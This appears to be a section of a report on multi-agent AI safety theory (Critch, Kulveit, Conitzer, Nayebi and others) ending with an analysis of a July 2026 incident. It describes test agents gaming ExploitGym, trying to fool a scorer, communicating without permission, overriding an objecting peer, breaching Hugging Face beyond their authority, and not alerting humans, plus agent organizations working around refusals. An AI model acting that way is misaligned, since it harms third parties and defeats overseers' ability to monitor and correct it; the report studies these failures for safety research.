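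Bowkis and colleagues see two remaining approaches. Developers could train agents on research that people can check and hope the skill carries over to research that people can't, or they could break a hard judgement into parts that people can assess. The first approach requires predicting how training generalizes, and the second still requires a way to combine correlated evidence.

Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about empirical alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he says he thinks much of it is like ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. One commenter replies that capabilities research can ultimately be checked against hard measures such as revenue, and can recover from its failures, whereas alignment research depends on human judgement that may be wrong. Chen and colleagues' results support Carlsmith where good benchmarks exist,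 but they can't show what happens without such benchmarks.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR's finding that AI help has made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast suggests that the loop in which AI helps build its successors is already running, with people involved. How fast agents finish individual tasks is a poor guide to the overall speed. If coding takes half the time of a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed, unless AI also shortened the other half.

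Researchers' impressions of how much AI speeds up their work may not be reliable. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the trial is weak evidence of how AI affects speed today, but it is a good reason to prefer timed comparisons to surveys.

The game theorist Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, asked a commercial AI system to train the largest language model it could. It trained a small one without further help and improved it when asked. As he says, this shows that AI can carry out many of the steps, but it doesn't show that AI can invent a better kind of model. He also quotes Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), which argues that recursive improvement alone wouldn't immediately change industry or markets, because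 steps such as learning a drug's long-term effects can't be hurried.

### Whether to start the loop

Conitzer also models the decision to start recursive self-improvement as a game between two developers. A developer who starts it gains a benefit of 1 but imposes an expected harm of r on both. If both start, the harm may be 2r. But if such processes are either always disastrous or always harmless, a second one adds no risk, so the harm is still r.

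| What happens | Your payoff if risks add up, r = 0.75 | Your payoff if risks add up, r = 1.5 | Your payoff if the risk is shared, r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Only you start | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Only your rival starts | −0.75 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With r at 0.75 and risks that add up, each developer does better by starting whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither started. This prisoner's dilemma arises only when r is between 0.5 and 1. With r at 1.5, starting is a mistake even for a developer who cares only about itself. If the risk is shared, it is stable for both developers to start or for neither to start. Neither wants to start first, but if one is going to start anyway, the other may as well start too. Conitzer compares this to neighbours who light candles in a house that may be highly flammable, and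 he thinks they should be able to agree not to light them.

The game takes r as given, but Conitzer doubts that people understand the process well enough to estimate r. A loop that takes off might produce a much stronger version of present AI that still works mostly through computers. It might produce systems that run factories and robots but reason in ways people can follow. Or people might not understand what the systems are doing at all, and so be unable to give useful feedback, just as a dog couldn't advise its owner on whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

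For the same reason, he thinks that fully automating alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms. If people take no further part, building the automated researcher is their last piece of alignment work, and they would do it without knowing which of these outcomes to prepare for. Supporters could reply that people can hand over the work gradually and review each generation's assessment of the next. But people would have to keep recognizing bad assessments, which Bowkis and colleagues expect to become harder as the agents improve.

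## Many AI systems and the institutions around them

In Conitzer's game, two developers can each make the choice that is best for them and both end up worse off. The problem comes from how their choices combine, so studying either developer's training process alone would not reveal it. Some theorists therefore study the whole collective of AI systems, the people and companies that use them, and the markets and governments that set the rules for all of them.

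### From AI services to sandbox economies

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a contract, designing a chip or training another service. Some of them do AI research, so the collection can improve quickly even if no single system improves itself. Drexler argues that such a collection could do everything people expect of a superintelligence, so developers wouldn't need to build one agent with long-term goals. People could still misuse the services, or connect them into a system that behaves much like such an agent.

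The collection may also acquire abilities that none of its parts has. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do most of the intellectual work that people do, may first appear in a group of less capable agents. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. For example, one agent might search company records, another write software and a third hire people for physical work. If the agents can buy each other's services, the group can take on projects that none could complete alone, and testing each agent separately for safety would miss that ability.

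In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents should trade in virtual "sandbox economies", with barriers between these and the human economy, and with audits, reputations and oversight. They classify such economies by whether anyone designed them and by how easily their effects reach the outside world. They suggest that higher-risk sectors may require agents to prove themselves in a sealed economy first. If nobody designs a separate economy, they expect agents to trade in the ordinary one with few barriers. A sealed economy is safer, but its agents can't sell to anyone outside it, so their owners will have a reason to open it.

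### Processes that don't depend on who carries them out

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch focuses more on processes than on their members. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look at something, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. The process is robust because it recovers from disturbances, and agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who takes which step. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the idea and posts as tkgilbert, explains that roles such as producer and consumer predict the outcome better than the choices of particular firms.

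Critch's main example is the Production Web. Companies adopt software that can manage their staff, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade with each other faster and faster, until they can run an economy without people. Goods are cheap for a while, so it is hard to prove harm in court. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

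He tells the story three ways. In one version, managers lose their jobs before engineers do, and in another, engineers lose theirs first. In the third, banks automate to keep up with their customers. All three end the same way because competition keeps rewarding whoever produces faster. Such a process could continue even after developers had replaced every AI system in it, so it does well on the test of identity.

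The stories illustrate robustness but aren't evidence for it, since Critch chose how they end. We would like to disturb the process and see whether it recovers, as with Flint's optimizing systems, but nobody can rerun an economy with different companies.

The stories suggest intervening in the process, by reducing the pressure to produce, as well as in the individual agents, by giving each of them strong preferences against pushing people aside. Critch thinks both are valuable and probably necessary, but he admits that people still have to work out how much competitive pressure is tolerable.

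### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), extend this kind of argument from the economy to culture and the state. They argue that these systems have served people fairly well partly because the systems can't run without people. Suppose a government gets 70 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages, so whoever is in power has a reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to work. If AI takes over most jobs and that share falls to 10 per cent, people can still vote, but the government depends on them much less.

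Each loss of influence can cause others. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and media campaigns that make further automation easier. *Gradual Disempowerment* also cites an account by Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies prefer to deal with other automated companies because it is quicker. People might eventually have no way to change course, even if no AI system had ever seized power.

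*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption needs a defence, because AI depends on chip factories, power grids and customers with money, and a society whose institutions are failing may stop providing them. A slump that ended investment in AI would break the feedback loop, although it would also do a good deal of harm.

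### Agents made of agents

Richard Ngo wants a single theory of agency that applies at every scale, from the competing motives inside one person to companies and countries. In *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency* (2025), he treats a large agent as a coalition of smaller ones that want different things. The members have to decide together what the coalition will do, and this can fail if some of them gain by misrepresenting what they want.

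The expected-utility rule doesn't describe such coalitions well. Suppose three agents buy pipe together and decide by majority vote:

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Copper | Plastic | Steel |
| B | Plastic | Steel | Copper |
| C | Steel | Copper | Plastic |

Each agent's preferences are coherent, but two of the three prefer copper to plastic, two prefer plastic to steel, and two prefer steel to copper. The group therefore has the same cyclic preferences as the purchasing agent that paid £3 to get its own pipe back, and a trader could exploit the group in the same way.

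Ngo's approach is a research programme without a finished theory, and not everyone thinks that collectives are agents. Critch avoids calling his processes agents because he expects the term to confuse more than it helps. The pipe example gives some support to his caution, since predicting what the group will do requires knowing how its members vote as well as what their goals are.

### Why alignment may not compose

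Suppose ten boiler shops buy valves from the same wholesaler, and each shop has an agent that can hoard valves. Hoarding is worth 3 to the agent's own shop, but it raises wholesale prices, which costs every shop 1, including its own. An agent that hoards therefore gains its shop 2, whatever the other nine do. If all ten hoard, each shop gets 3 − 10 = −7. Every agent has served its shop faithfully, but every shop is worse off than if none had hoarded.

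In general, this happens when:

cost to each client < benefit to the agent's own client < number of agents × cost to each client

Whether hoarding harms the clients depends on the number of agents. With two shops, each client would gain 1 if both agents hoarded. With three, the clients would break even, and with four, each would lose 1. A developer who tested the agents in pairs would find nothing wrong. A takeoff could make the agents harmful by increasing their number, even if they didn't change.

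Whether alignment composes also depends on the rules. If an authority charged each shop slightly more than 2 for hoarding, the agents would stop hoarding without being retrained.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it takes account of everyone it affects. The ten agents are directly aligned but not socially aligned. In one of the paper's examples, a developer, Mark, builds a system to increase engagement on a social network. He learns that it also increases political polarization, but leaves it running. Making the system follow Mark's wishes more closely wouldn't help, so Korinek and Balwit look to laws, social norms and other forms of governance. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain, and they concede that the ideal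 version of social alignment is unattainable in practice.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that a group of AI systems may lack a safety property that all its members have, such as accepting correction, and may have a dangerous ability that no member has. Its example is GTG-1002, an espionage campaign in which attackers split their work into pieces so that each request to Claude looked harmless.

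### How much communication agreement takes

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) asks how much people and AI systems have to communicate before they agree on what is good. He models alignment as approximate agreement rather than as doing what people intend.

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains the idea with a person called Alice and a robot called Rob. Suppose Alice rates a proposed repair at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Rob rates it at 0.4. When Alice announces her rating, Rob can rule out any state of the world in which she would have announced a different one. He then recalculates his own rating and announces it, and Alice does the same. They agree once their ratings differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ. With N agents and M objectives, every pair of agents has to agree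 on every objective.

Nayebi proves that in some cases, no method of communication can achieve this with fewer bits than:

a constant × M × N² × log(1/ε)

The proof assumes favorable conditions for the agents, who reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power, and exchange messages without noise or interference. It doesn't require them to start with the same beliefs.

Suppose there are five objectives, the ratings must agree to within 1/1,024, and we ignore the constant. Using base-2 logarithms, ten agents need 5 × 10² × 10 = 5,000 bits, and a thousand agents need 50 million bits, or about 6 megabytes. For a short list of objectives, this bound alone is hardly an obstacle. It could become an obstacle if someone tries to encode all human values separately, because the number of objectives, M, could then be enormous.

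For a narrower class of methods, in which each message changes beliefs only gradually, Nayebi proves a higher bound:

a constant × M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε))

D is the number of possible states of the world, and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. If forty yes-or-no facts matter, D is about 1.1 trillion. With five objectives, ten agents and a ν of 0.1, the bound is about 55 trillion bits. If the agents start with the same beliefs, ν is zero and the large term disappears, so copies of one model might agree after exchanging few bits, though they might also share mistakes.

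Nayebi recommends choosing a small set of values that people can agree on, and concentrating safety checks on the situations where errors would do the most harm. If a dangerous situation occurs once in a million cases, 100,000 random tests have only about a 10 per cent chance of including it. In reward hacking, a system scores well in a way its developers didn't intend. Nayebi concludes that some reward hacking is inevitable in a large enough world.

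The lower bounds show that hard cases exist, but typical cases may be much easier. Agreement also isn't enough to prevent harm. The ten shop owners and their agents could agree exactly on how much hoarding harms everyone, and each agent would still gain 2 for its client by hoarding.

### Experiments with organizations of agents

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to organizations of agents running on the same model. They counted a system as aligned if it followed its developer's published rules of behaviour.

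Ten of the tasks asked a consultancy for a business proposal, each in a situation based on a real case in which a US federal agency had punished a company. For example, one client was a regional bank that wanted to raise its profits. In the real case, Countrywide Financial had done this through discriminatory lending. In the organizations, managers, specialists and interns emailed each other and produced a joint proposal. The single agent had to act out a discussion among similar roles before it wrote, so the difference between the two wasn't simply that the organization considered more points of view.

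With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations did better than single agents on business goals but scored 2.92 points lower on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the gap came from single agents refusing more often, since a refusal got a perfect ethics score. Leaving out the refusals reduced the gap to 2.27 points. On a task about selling painkillers, single agents averaged 5.16 and organizations 3.42. An AI model graded the proposals, but people who rated 74 of them without knowing which system wrote them found the same gap.

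The other two tasks were for a software team. One was to recommend 50 news articles that would get as many views as possible, using data in which false stories tended to attract more views. A project manager divided the work among several programmers. Shen and colleagues found that agents working on a narrow part of a problem tended to lose sight of ethical constraints on the whole problem.

Agents that did object had little effect. When one refused to take part in a proposal, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Suppose, for illustration, that eight agents each have an independent 30 per cent chance of refusing a bad request. If the organization works around anyone who refuses, it turns the request down only when all eight refuse, which happens less than once in 10,000 times. If any agent could veto the request, the organization would turn it down 94 per cent of the time. Agents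 that share a model wouldn't refuse independently, so the real difference would be smaller, but it would still depend on the organization's rule for handling refusals, which isn't part of any agent.

Shen and colleagues also had agents review each other's work, but simple versions of this didn't close the gap. Anthropic, where most of the researchers work, concludes that alignment research has to go beyond single agents. But the researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, and they don't claim that every model behaves this way. How we judge the results also depends on whom we think the agents answer to, because the organizations broke more of the developer's rules but gave their clients more of what they asked for.

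*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects several findings about groups of AI agents. In one study, agents conformed to one another until the group held the opposite of each agent's default opinion. In another, agents with a shared goal did worse when they could talk privately, although they didn't always carry out the schemes they discussed. A third found that changing the order in which agents interact can change a group's decision even if the models and prompts stay the same. One agent in July's attack on Hugging Face knew that the attack was outside its task, but gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue.

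Großmann also quotes Anthropic's 2026 conclusion that coordination "doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level". ZenML's *Multiagent AI Systems in Production* attributes this work to Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which ran experiments in several domains. The word "naturally" leaves open whether developers could train agents to coordinate or design rules that make coordination easy.

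Identical agents in a group may also develop unequal influence. In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, Auber (2026) gave language-model agents a shared canvas and no collective goal. Each agent controlled a 20-by-20-pixel square and could see everyone else's. At first, 25 agents drew elaborate pictures of their own and ignored the overall image. When Auber limited how much they could describe, they began to converge, and some attracted more attention than others. In the last phase, they also tried to predict the canvas and could see who predicted best. The others followed the best predictors, which reinforced the ranking, perhaps because an agent that others copy can more easily guess what they will draw.

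Auber calls the experiments preliminary. The hierarchy in the last phase isn't very surprising, since the agents could see a ranking and favoured high-ranked agents when choosing whom to imitate. The slight inequality that appeared before the ranking was introduced is more interesting but weaker evidence.

### Whether success carries over to the next level

Großmann concludes that success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. Developers might agree on a clear target but fail to train a model that meets it in every situation. Models that do meet it could still form a harmful collective. A well-behaved collective of AI systems could still do harm when people and institutions react to it.

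His example of the last problem is software that tells police where to patrol. Police record more crime wherever they spend more time, so the software sends them back. Two districts may have the same amount of crime, but the one that starts with more recorded crime can end up with most of the patrols. This can happen even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go.

Researchers could respond by testing groups of agents as well as individuals. Großmann supports this but thinks the same problem then arises for the group, because it still has to operate in a society. That society's values may also change as people get used to AI, so a system could help change the standards people judge it by.

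His argument supports "doesn't guarantee" better than it supports the paper's title. He acknowledges that none of these experiments established that the individual agents started out perfectly aligned. Many of the mathematical results he cites concern worst cases. Even if alignment doesn't compose in general, it might compose under conditions that people can identify and enforce, as it does for the ten shops if hoarding costs enough. Engineers write rules about which arrangements of safe parts to allow, because they don't expect every arrangement to be safe.

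The widest boundary, around society as a whole, also makes it harder to say whose intentions we should judge the system by. We can judge the pricing agent by what its owner intends because she is outside it. But everyone whose intentions might count is inside society, and they want different things.

Institutions also affect individual models. Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, point out that before customers use a model, a company has decided who will rate its answers, what guidelines the raters will follow and how to settle their disagreements. If the firm that makes the pricing agent hires shop owners but no customers as raters, the agent will probably learn the owners' idea of a fair price. Someone who examines the finished model might find out which values it has, but not how it got them.

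### Whether good assistants would prevent the harm

Paul Christiano replied to Critch that a company with aligned AI can automate everything, join the same network of trades and produce about as efficiently as its rivals. He asked at what point such a company would start using its resources against its shareholders' interests. He argued that capable assistants that served people faithfully would warn them that the drinking water was running out and help them do something about it. On this view, the Production Web ends in disaster only if its AI systems fail to serve the people they answer to.

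The reply works best when the problem is ignorance. In Critch's story, the companies' own board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them, and an honest assistant could tell them. But the ten shop owners could know everything about hoarding and still have a reason to continue, because an owner who stopped while the other nine carried on would lose 9 instead of 7.

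Their assistants would therefore have to arrange a binding agreement. Ending the hoarding is worth 7 to each owner, so the owners could afford an inspector, and AI might make such agreements much cheaper to negotiate and police. The reply still depends on a court or something like it to enforce them, and on the people at risk having assistants and something to bargain with. The shops' customers wouldn't be party to the owners' agreement, and owners who had learned to coordinate could also agree to keep prices high.

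Christiano's claim that aligned companies can keep up is probably the most important point of disagreement. Suppose aligned companies and careless ones each start with half the economy. If the aligned companies grow by 100 per cent a year and the careless ones by 110 per cent, the aligned companies' share will fall to about 27 per cent after 20 years. If serving shareholders faithfully doesn't slow their growth, their share will stay at half. Shen and colleagues' results don't settle this, because their agents' job was to win business for a client, and nobody had asked them to look out for collective harm.

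It also matters when good assistants arrive. If they arrive while people's work and votes still count, a warning can lead to a new law. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about how people lose influence, the same warning might achieve very little ten years later.

### Who could step in

If one shop owner stops her agent from hoarding, the other nine owners lose 6 each instead of 7. All ten agents contribute equally to the harm. A boundary around all ten shops includes the whole cause but makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. Großmann wants the people who deploy agents or supply them with resources to remain identifiable and accountable, which would at least stop them from blaming the system.

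A developer can retrain a model without anyone's permission, but very few people can change the rules for a whole industry, and fewer still can do it across several countries. Critch's partial answer is that it is sometimes easier to persuade a whole group not to go to a restaurant than to persuade one member to leave the group. That is plausible for friends who can all hear each other and have no reason to race, but less so for companies that lose customers to any rival that refuses to join them.

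Explanations at this level can also be too easy, because we could blame competitive pressure for almost any disaster after the fact. Großmann similarly complains that "misalignment" becomes a catch-all if every bad outcome counts as evidence of it. A claim about a collective is more useful if it predicts which changes would prevent the harm and which wouldn't.

Researchers could test such predictions in sandbox economies. They could run a sealed market a thousand times, removing a different agent or changing a different rule each time. If the hoarding recurred whichever agent they removed, but stopped when they introduced a charge, they would have good evidence for an agent-agnostic process and a remedy to try. The remedy might still fail outside the sandbox, where the shops' owners could lobby against the charge.

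## One incident under each description, and how to choose

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack involved copies of two models, a history of training, a false belief and several missed warnings, so a theorist could use any of the seven objects to describe it.

### What happened

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three outside investigators found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of the investigators work for METR, and the third is Redwood Research's chief scientist.

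OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible to solve through the specified flaw, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Starting on 7 July, the company launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 95 per cent of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

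On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found it could leave messages in a software store the agents shared, and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They put much of their effort into fooling this scorer. On 11 July they got into Hugging Face's systems, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent got its flag, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

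Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two motives overlapped. An AI system classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, labelling 97 as wanting information about the scorer and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. Copies of that model had joined the attack, and the investigators can't rule out that it misled them.

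Many of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company learned that it was responsible when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and was told they already had been.

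Agents in training had been leaving each other messages since May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of these messages late that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warning signs.

### Seven readings of one attack

The readings that follow are this report's own, and neither account proposes them.

Under Flint's definition, the system is the whole research environment, including the agents, their tasks, the shared computers and the staff. On 6 July, after heavy use by agents had caused an outage, OpenAI replaced the software store, which erased its messages. Two days later, agents had a new message board. In Flint's terms, the system absorbed a disturbance and returned to its target set. This explains why erasing the messages achieved so little, but not why agents wanted to communicate. We also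 can't infer much about the size of the basin of attraction from one recovery. Researchers could rerun the test in a sealed environment, remove the impossible tasks from some runs and the shared store from others, and count how often a board appears.

For Shimi, it matters most whether people could have stopped the attack in time. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in, so detection alone took too long. But Hugging Face ended the intrusion within about two days, so this wasn't unbounded atomic optimization in the full sense. This reading suggests measuring response times, though they wouldn't explain why the agents attacked. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it made this estimate already knowing what to look for. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless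 they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

If we study a single agent, its goal of passing the test explains much of its behavior. Omohundro's argument predicts that a stuck agent will seek resources useful for many plans, and 66 of the 100 classified agents wanted shared infrastructure or credentials. The goal doesn't easily explain why some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others. One of them, which had a very large budget left, hesitated until its peers persuaded it. A theorist could add "helping peers" to its utility function, but only after seeing what it did. Researchers could measure how often a lone agent stops and reports that a task is impossible, which OpenAI is now training its models to do.

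The agents' world model was accurate enough for them to break into Hugging Face but wrong about how OpenAI would grade them. If they had known how they would be graded, most would have had little reason to attack. They could have submitted the flags they had obtained by cheating, and OpenAI might have recorded an excellent result. A better world model would therefore have prevented the attack but concealed the cheating. This reading doesn't explain why the agents were willing to break in at all. It suggests comparing what agents believe about their test with the facts, and telling agents that some tasks may be impossible.

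A language model's behaviour depends on its standing instructions and surrounding software as well as its network. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. That figure combines the effects of both, so researchers should next vary them separately. Using the same protections in internal tests could reduce the risk, but developers often remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. Describing the system this way explains little about the impossible tasks or the influence of other agents.

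An account of the process that made the model starts in the spring, when agents in a training run that contributed to the research model increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and communicated without permission. Training reinforced some of the probing. OpenAI believes the communication began as a side effect of training in which agents were allowed to work together. This history explains why the agents were ready to cheat and cooperate, but not why that readiness led them to Hugging Face that week. Developers could track the rates of probing and unauthorized communication during every training run and investigate when they rise. All the evidence for this account comes from OpenAI, because the independent investigation did not cover training.

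The last description covers all the agents and the institution around them. The agents divided up the work, appointed coordinators and set up rules for vetoing one another's plans. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, even with much more time. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack joined in. One agent objected that it had no authority to harm real systems, then continued when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The collective also includes OpenAI's staff. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know the significance of the messages that colleagues had seen in May.

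It isn't clear whether the process was agent-agnostic in Critch's sense. Activity fell after the main coordinators stopped, but so many other agents stopped with them that we can't tell whether new coordinators would have taken over. Researchers could test this by removing only the coordinators from a simulated attack. Remedies include blocking unapproved channels, training agents to distrust instructions from strangers and giving staff clear rules for raising an alarm. This reading doesn't explain why the agents trusted each other so readily.

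All seven readings benefit from hindsight. Großmann notes that negligence law judges an act by what people could have known beforehand. By that standard, the process and the collective are the best readings. In June, someone tracking the training run could have seen the rates rising, and someone looking for contact between agents could have found messages. A test of one agent with ChatGPT's usual protections might have found nothing.

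### Scores on the five tests

These scores are also this report's own judgements. They apply to takeoffs in general and use the July attack as one piece of evidence.

| Object | Cause | Identity | Measurement | Intervention | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole physical system | Good: the boundary can include every cause | Poor: growth may change the target | Poor: nobody can rerun a takeoff | Fair: people can change what sets the target | Poor: a larger system may have a different basin |
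| Unbounded atomic optimization | Fair: it covers the pressure but not the bad proxy | Good: it fits any technology | Poor: it has no unit | Poor: the remedy depends on the mechanism | Fair: it covers larger systems but predicts little about them |
| Single agent | Fair: it misses harm that arises between agents | Fair: the agent may change itself | Fair: tests depend on guessing the right goals | Good: developers can retrain it or switch it off | Poor: agents behave differently in groups |
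| World model | Poor: the harm comes from how someone uses it | Good: it remains a predictor | Good: researchers can check predictions against events | Fair: developers can limit its use, but rivals may not | Poor: predictions fail when the world changes |
| Parts of a language model | Fair: they leave out the tasks and other agents | Fair: a persona may outlast its network | Good: researchers can vary each part separately | Good: developers control the parts | Poor: a new prompt can change behaviour greatly |
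| Process that makes successors | Fair: it explains habits but not the setting | Fair: it lasts as long as the procedure does | Fair: developers can track it, but over few generations so far | Good: developers choose the data and rewards | Fair: results hold if the procedure stays fixed |
| Collective | Good: it includes agents, staff and rules | Good: it can survive changes of member | Poor: there are too many interactions to read | Fair: rules can help but need wide agreement | Fair: results depend on numbers and rules |

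Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because the five tests don't matter equally. The process that makes successors is the only object with no poor score, but its scores mostly depend on developers keeping the procedure fixed, which they may not do during a takeoff.

### What each choice gives up

Broader studies are less precise. The collective includes the agents' first messages in May, the outage and the staff who didn't pass on a warning. But studying even one week of the agents' activity took Wijk and colleagues about $400,000 in computing credits, and their AI assistants wrote over a thousand pages that nobody could fully check. Comparing one network with and without ChatGPT's protections is much easier to repeat, but it doesn't cover the missed warning.

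A description that stays true as systems change usually contains less detail. OpenAI's security team closed a known weakness in early July, and agents soon found others. A description based on that weakness would have been out of date within days. "Agents with impossible tasks look for help" would still have been true, but an engineer couldn't have used it to work out which system to repair.

A good explanation may also give developers no useful place to intervene. The false belief about the scorer helps explain why the attack happened, but correcting it would not have stopped the cheating. A monitor might have stopped the attack even if nobody understood the motive. When time is short, developers may reasonably start with the monitor, but if they never look for the cause, they may miss the next problem because it looks different from this one.

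### Several versions of one problem

Theorists can choose different objects to study. Shimi argues in a Conjecture essay that a field can pursue several concrete versions of one abstract problem. A theorist can make the problem concrete by assuming a mechanism for unbounded atomic optimization. Some researchers assume neural networks like today's, and Byrnes assumes learning algorithms like the brain's. In its early work, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) assumed a hand-written program just good enough to start improving itself. Critch assumes that the economy does the optimizing.

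Theorists can also leave the mechanism unspecified and study one kind of intervention, such as finding an exact description of human values so that no system has to pursue a proxy. Or they can start with the tools they have and look for a version of the problem that those tools can handle.

Each added assumption lets researchers ask more questions. If they assume neural networks, for example, they can ask whether a network could influence its own training, a question that has no obvious counterpart for an economy. Using several descriptions also protects the field if one guess about the future is wrong.

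Shimi acknowledges that a concrete version may be far easier than the real problem, or may be a different problem. But the strongest objection is that all the versions can inherit a mistake in the abstraction. The attack on Hugging Face did harm even though people could interrupt it, so a field that studied only uninterruptible optimization might have overlooked it. Researchers would do better to keep more than one abstraction, as well as more than one concrete version.

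### Whether foundational research depends on takeoff speed

Researchers in agent foundations study what agents are and how they reason. According to *We are confused about agency*, most established programmes in the field focus on one confusion about agency that seems relevant to safety. One such confusion is what it means for a system to reliably let another correct it. Researchers disagree about whether answers would help in a fast takeoff, a slow one or neither.

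The case for studying fast takeoffs is that developers might get only one attempt, so a theory that worked the first time would be very valuable. The strongest objection is that developers probably wouldn't use the theory. They would keep using easier methods that rely on a slow takeoff, and discover too late that they were in a fast one. To make a difference, foundational research would have to provide warning signs convincing enough to make them stop, or a method so good that they would choose it anyway.

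Other researchers think foundations will help most if there is more time. AI progress might stall, or governments might halt work on superintelligence while weaker AI systems study alignment. People who already understood the foundations could then judge the AI systems' work better. How much better depends on how much of that work requires new concepts and how quickly people lose the ability to follow it. A critic replies that a halt would provide the time for slow research, so it makes sense to wait for one. This objection is serious, but it assumes the halt would be long enough to train experts from scratch.

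One could also argue for giving foundational research low priority in a slow takeoff with many developers. They could test real neural networks and fix what went wrong, while coordinating rivals would get harder. Defenders of foundational research respond by pointing to the alignment tax, the extra time and resources needed to build a safe system instead of an unsafe one that does the same job. A low tax helps a careful developer win a fast race and makes it easier for many developers to accept safety measures in a slow one. They might all agree to 1 per cent more training time, but probably not to a hundred times the computing power and three more years of tests.

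If that is right, the speed of takeoff matters less than whether foundational research would lower the tax. Nobody has shown that it would.

The July attack also suggests that a single speed may not describe every stage. Agents had been leaving messages since May, so people had weeks to notice, but once the attack began, hundreds of agents joined within hours. A theory that assumes people have time to make corrections may suit the first stage but fail in the second.

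### Replacing agency as the central concept

In *What, if not agency?*, Demski (2025) explains a more radical proposal by another theorist, Sahil, though Demski doesn't agree with all of it. Sahil thinks AI research has inherited too much from the economist's picture of a single agent, in which intelligence is something that thrives almost anywhere. He would rather developers build "co-agency", something in which almost any person thrives. Demski compares the single agent to a robot superhero who fixes everything, and co-agency to a powered suit that turns its wearer into the hero.

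The system to study and protect is then a network of care. When someone has an infection, the immune system responds first. If that isn't enough, the person, their family and eventually a hospital may step in. We don't need to divide this network into agents to ask which threats it can handle. Sahil regards AI risks as risks of indifference, in which some decision is cut off from a network that could have prevented the harm. The indifference may lie in the AI system or in the person using it.

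This way of thinking fits part of the July attack well. A team saw something wrong in May, but its concern didn't reach the people who needed it. In their search, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human but didn't. Someone studying the network of care would look for where the warning stopped, and might give agents an easy way to report a problem.

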